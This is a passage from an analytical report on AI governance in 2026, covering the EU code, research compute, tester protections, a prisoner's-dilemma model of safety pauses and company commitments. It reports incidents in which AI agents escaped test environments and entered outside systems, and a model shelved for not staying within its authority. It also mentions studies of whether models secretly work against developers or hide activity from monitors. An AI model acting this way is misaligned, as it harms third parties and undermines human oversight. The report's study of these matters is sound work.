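Meta must still comply with the Act, even though it refused to sign the voluntary code. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while other companies must persuade the Commission in another way. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike NIH, the EU can penalise any company that offers a model in Europe, regardless of who funded the research.

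The code is good evidence against the claim that it is "simply too late". Academics led the drafting at least five years after companies had overtaken them on models, computing power and new PhDs, and most of the leading Western companies accepted the result. The authority of a legislature made up for the grant money the academics lacked. Berg had opposed legislation in the 1970s, but without a law, this code would probably have achieved no more than the principles of 2017.

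Berg's supporters can still argue that acting late weakened the drafters' position, because they had to work with companies that held most of the technical evidence and could threaten to keep products out of Europe. An earlier code might have kept the stronger rules on outside evaluators, but it might equally have focused on the wrong risks. The code shows that academics can still write rules that companies formally accept. It is too soon to know how firmly the Commission will enforce those rules, and only enforcement will show whether they can stop a company from doing something it badly wants to do.

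### Computing power for outside researchers

Academics can help write rules without training a frontier model, as Bengio did. But to check whether a company's claims are true, they may need to rerun its tests or study a similar model, which requires computing power. The computing power used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* At that rate, it grows nearly 150-fold over a three-year grant, so a machine that seems more than adequate when scientists apply can be far too small by the time the grant ends.

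Even the best public machines are far behind corporate ones. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 advanced AI chips, while xAI's Colossus in Memphis had about 200,000 in March of that year. Universities also struggle to pay the engineers who keep such systems running. Stanford HAI's leaders propose that several universities across continents share research centres, with pooled data, computers and professional staff.

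The main American proposal is the National AI Research Resource, a shared system of computers, data and training for researchers. A federal task force recommended it in January 2023 and estimated that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation (NSF) began a pilot a year later, using computer time and other help from government agencies and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. In 2025 NSF invited bids to run a permanent operations centre, offering up to $35 million over five years to manage the resource but not to buy the computers the task force had recommended.

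Researchers can also apply to ACCESS, an older NSF programme that gives small amounts of computer time quickly and larger amounts after competitive review. It has served more than 2,000 institutions. In November 2026, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* still treated it as an open question whether such schemes would reach researchers at poorer institutions. Company donations make these resources affordable, but academics may then check a company's models with computer time that the company or its suppliers donated.

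Matching the companies would cost a great deal and may not be necessary. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson argued that governments should aim to give academics enough capacity to audit companies' models, or to build alternatives that serve the public, rather than aim for academics to do a particular share of AI research. An audit usually costs much less than training a model, particularly if the company provides the model.

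### Access to models and protection for testers

More computers would not let a professor examine a model that a company has not released. So far, scientists at government institutes have had more access to unreleased models than those at universities. In 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Their staff are publicly funded scientists in Berg's sense, and they had the early access he would have wanted, but only under agreements that the company was free to refuse. University researchers usually study the version that any customer can buy, with its safeguards switched on, and may not be told when the company changes it.

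Academic scientists can also get into trouble for testing companies' AI models. Many companies' terms of service forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and researchers who try may lose their accounts or fear a lawsuit. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" in which companies would promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and report their findings responsibly, and would stop suspending those people's accounts. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter supporting the idea.

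American copyright law also creates a risk for researchers, because it restricts bypassing digital locks. Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption for testing AI models for bias and other harms. The office recommended against it in October 2024, partly because it thought the main obstacles came from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

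The European code provides part of the safe harbor. Signatories agree to give suitable outside evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with fewer safeguards, and not to retaliate against those evaluators for good-faith testing. But each company still sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and companies that have not signed, such as Meta, have made no such promise.

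## Whether AI companies keep the norms they set

A company that signs the European code or publishes a safety policy makes a promise that may become expensive to keep. The promise is hardest to keep when competitors have made no such promise, or when nobody can tell whether they are keeping theirs.

### Why a costly norm can fail among rivals

Suppose two companies, A and B, must each decide whether to pause work on a risky model. The table shows illustrative numbers for what each company gains, with A's gain first.

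| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B pauses, company A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. So A does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both continue and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by pausing together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI companies.

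Now suppose an inspector can see who continued and impose a penalty of 2. A company that continues alone gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get by pausing. If its rival continues too, it gets −1 instead of 0. Pausing is now better in both cases, so both companies pause and neither is penalized.

The inspector has to be fairly reliable. Continuing was worth 1 more than pausing in each case, so the expected penalty must be greater than 1 to make the companies pause. If the inspector notices only 40% of violations, the expected penalty is 0.8, and both companies go back to continuing.

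These numbers cover only the companies' gains, not the harm to everyone else. They also apply to a single decision, whereas real companies deal with each other for years and can reward or punish each other's conduct. There are more than two companies, and some are in countries where an American inspector has no authority. A company with a long lead may lose little by pausing, and an executive who thought continuing would ruin her own company would not value continuing at 4. The example explains how a norm could fail even if both companies sincerely supported it, but only AI companies' conduct can show whether they face such a choice.

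### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Seven AI companies made safety promises to the White House in July 2023, and nine more joined them, the last being Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well all 16 had kept their promises. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had itself published by the end of 2024.

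The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. Some of that gap may exist because companies that train leading models and companies that mostly don't made the same promises.

Companies did best where a promise cost them little. All 16 described what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. The worst result was for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Companies averaged 17% on this promise, and 11 of them scored zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores.)

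The two-company example would predict this pattern, since good security is expensive and customers can't see it. But the scores measure public evidence rather than conduct. Companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and a detailed account of their security might help thieves. The scorers also sometimes gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Since they had no scores from before the promises, they could not tell whether the promises had changed anything. They mainly criticized the fact that nobody had set up a way to monitor the promises.

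The Seoul promise to publish frontier safety frameworks is easier to check. The sixteen companies had until the next summit, in February 2025. By GovAI's count, 12 companies, including Anthropic, have published one, so at least four of the sixteen have not. Publishing a framework is also much easier than following it when a model is ready for release.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety procedures could not keep up, which the companies in the example would not do. In a passage PC Gamer quotes, it wrote that its safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. The promise applied regardless of what competitors did, though Anthropic kept the right to revise it if they did not accept similar limits.

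Anthropic dropped the promise in the version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, and the reason it gave closely resembles the two-company example. It wrote that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

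In its announcement, Anthropic described practical problems besides its uncertainty about when a model had crossed a threshold. It said politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules, and that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which considered protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

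Openly withdrawing a promise has some advantage over quietly reinterpreting it. A company that must stop when it reaches a threshold has a strong reason to decide that it hasn't reached it, and a softer rule makes it easier to be candid. Anthropic did later tell investors that it had met its research threshold. But a promise to act alone is useful only when others are not acting, and Anthropic withdrew this one before any competitor had tested it. That supports Berg's suspicion of company researchers, because the firm most committed to the norm gave up its most demanding part once it expected that keeping it would be a disadvantage.

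Anthropic kept a conditional version. In an appendix to the policy, still there in July 2026, Anthropic commits to the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry if it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. In the example, this is like A promising to pause if it can see that B has paused. If B made the same promise and each could check on the other, both could get 3. Checking is the difficult part, and Anthropic wrote that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern every frontier developer.

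Since April 2026, the policy has also stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. This freedom is worth having, but it is not a commitment that outsiders can hold the company to.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

During tests and training in 2026, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) got out of controlled environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and entered other organisations' computer systems. Both companies then stopped some of their work. Altman called OpenAI's July incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training, Axios reported.

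| When | Company | What it stopped | Why | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | The July incident | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training | The test incidents it disclosed in July | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days |
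| September | OpenAI | The October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of internal safety tests | Shelved, with no new date announced at the time |
| November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | Safety concerns | At least six weeks |

During its September pause in training, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. They found previously unknown flaws, including some that let agents reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI also said that its agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

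On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood had not verified this.

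Most of these pauses were responses to incidents: OpenAI's in August and September, and Anthropic's in August. The July and August incidents had already affected other organisations. The companies had frontier safety frameworks throughout, and these did not prevent the harm. Pausing may have prevented further harm.

The shelved release is the best example of a norm working before a product reached customers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in late September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority. A framework should catch problems this way, before they can harm customers. But holding back a model does not make it safe to use inside the company. One of the models in OpenAI's July incident was also unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

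Anthropic's November delay also came before any known accident with the model. The delay followed the company's announcement that it had met its research threshold, so here the framework may have helped prompt it, even though the framework no longer required a pause.

These decisions count against the simplest reading of the example, in which no company ever pauses alone. Both companies stopped valuable work although no law required it and their rivals had not promised to stop. But the completed pauses lasted weeks at most, which a leading company can tolerate. Neither company has tried a pause of six months or a year. The example would apply better to a pause that long, because a competitor would have time to train and sell a stronger model.

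### Company scientists who ask for outside rules

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324 signatures. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

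OpenAI also supported the letter as a company. In a statement that Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the company said that AI might one day speed up model development so much that the world would need to slow it down.

Like the biologists who called for the 1974 moratorium, these employees worked on the technology that worried them. They are also evidence that company researchers do not always resist outside control. But the biologists stopped two types of experiment when they published their letter, while the AI employees kept working and asked for a way to slow down later.

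Part of the reason is that a biologist in 1974 could put off her own experiment, while an engineer who refused to help train a model could expect her employer to replace her. Amodei does not have that excuse, because he has the authority to stop training at Anthropic and later used it. The employees also asked for an international system for monitoring and slowing AI research, which was much harder to provide than an NIH advisory committee because nobody yet knew how to build one.

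It is harder to judge whether the employees were warning against their own interests, as Berg said the biologists had. In the two-company example, each company earns 1 without an inspector and 3 with one, so a purely selfish company would ask for inspection as long as it applied to its rival too. A request for rules that bind everyone is therefore weak evidence of altruism. Such a request may still be good advice, since the public also gains if the inspector prevents an accident.

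On 12 September Amodei went further in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work among their staff, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Three days earlier, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules. According to The Decoder, Amodei has compared the compulsory testing he wants to the work of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before they enter service.

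Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg disagreed that the whole industry needed to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, which suggests that he would leave such decisions to each company. President Trump also preferred this approach. He did not want to hold back an industry that was driving the economy, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that he praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

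The two-company example gives their position some support, because a rule that binds only American companies could leave a foreign competitor free to continue. Zuckerberg can also cite several companies that paused voluntarily. But self-policing is least reliable when a pause would be long and costly, and Amodei's other two proposals address those cases.

### How far the companies let evaluators in

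The promise to admit evaluators is a useful test of both companies because they made it publicly and outsiders can check whether they kept it. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Altman also promised "employee-like access".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the negotiations who said that by early October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking considerable control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got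 to know each other. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information removed, not to approve whole reports.

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic said embedded evaluators would be able to observe training, speak to staff and see how it built its models. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic is paying for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would fund their own work, which would avoid this problem.

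In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever is right, evaluators depend on employees to tell them what to examine, and dismissals like these may discourage employees from doing so.

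On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will assess the goals and monitoring of models in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.
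- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI gives models after training.
- Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it finds.

Apollo's terms are the clearest. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI and write two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but it can't ask them to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so.

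This arrangement gives Apollo useful evidence and some protection against censorship, but OpenAI still does not treat evaluators like employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to staff at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

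The terms also vary between evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

By December, OpenAI had so far kept only part of its promise, and Anthropic had named an evaluator whose independence is open to question. Both had still gone further than before the July incident. The three researchers from METR and Redwood who investigated that incident spent only six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than people.

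Better access will not solve every problem with evaluation. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that test results often reveal little about how a model will behave in other settings. Evaluators also cannot stop a release or fine anyone, so in the example they may help an inspector see who continued, but someone else has to impose the penalty.

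### What now binds the companies

On 29 September Trump presented an accord signed by executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They pledged to monitor their systems' abilities, check whether the systems follow human intentions, and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The auditor could provide the monitoring that Wang and colleagues found missing from the 2023 promises. But the accord is voluntary, and no agency can penalise a company for hiring a lenient auditor or ignoring an auditor's findings.

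State laws go further. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has a similar law, which grew out of a bill Anthropic supported. The main duties in the California and New York laws apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Lawfare. Start-ups dispute that this spares them the cost of complying.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety policy. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer with these duties, and a much smaller share for the largest. A company deciding whether to delay an important model might reasonably treat it as a minor expense. Bad publicity or a court order could cost the company much more.

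On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of trouble before the July incident and misled the public about its safety. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These cases do not amount to 80 confirmed attacks. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

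The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, a defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The other remedies could matter far more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. A judge who agreed would impose something like the penalty in the example, but only after the harm and probably after years of argument.

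A federal law could apply the same rules to every American company in advance. The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require developers of the largest models to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents, and submit to review by independent organisations, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The original bill would also have stopped states from adding their own requirements in these areas. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a new version that would preserve stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

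Technology companies want one national standard because, they say, conflicting state rules are expensive, especially for small firms. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, answers that states acted because Congress did not. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, he objects to a proposal to block state rules for three years, a period he calls "a lifetime in AI". Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December. Democrats will control both houses from January and have promised to investigate AI companies. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may move faster.
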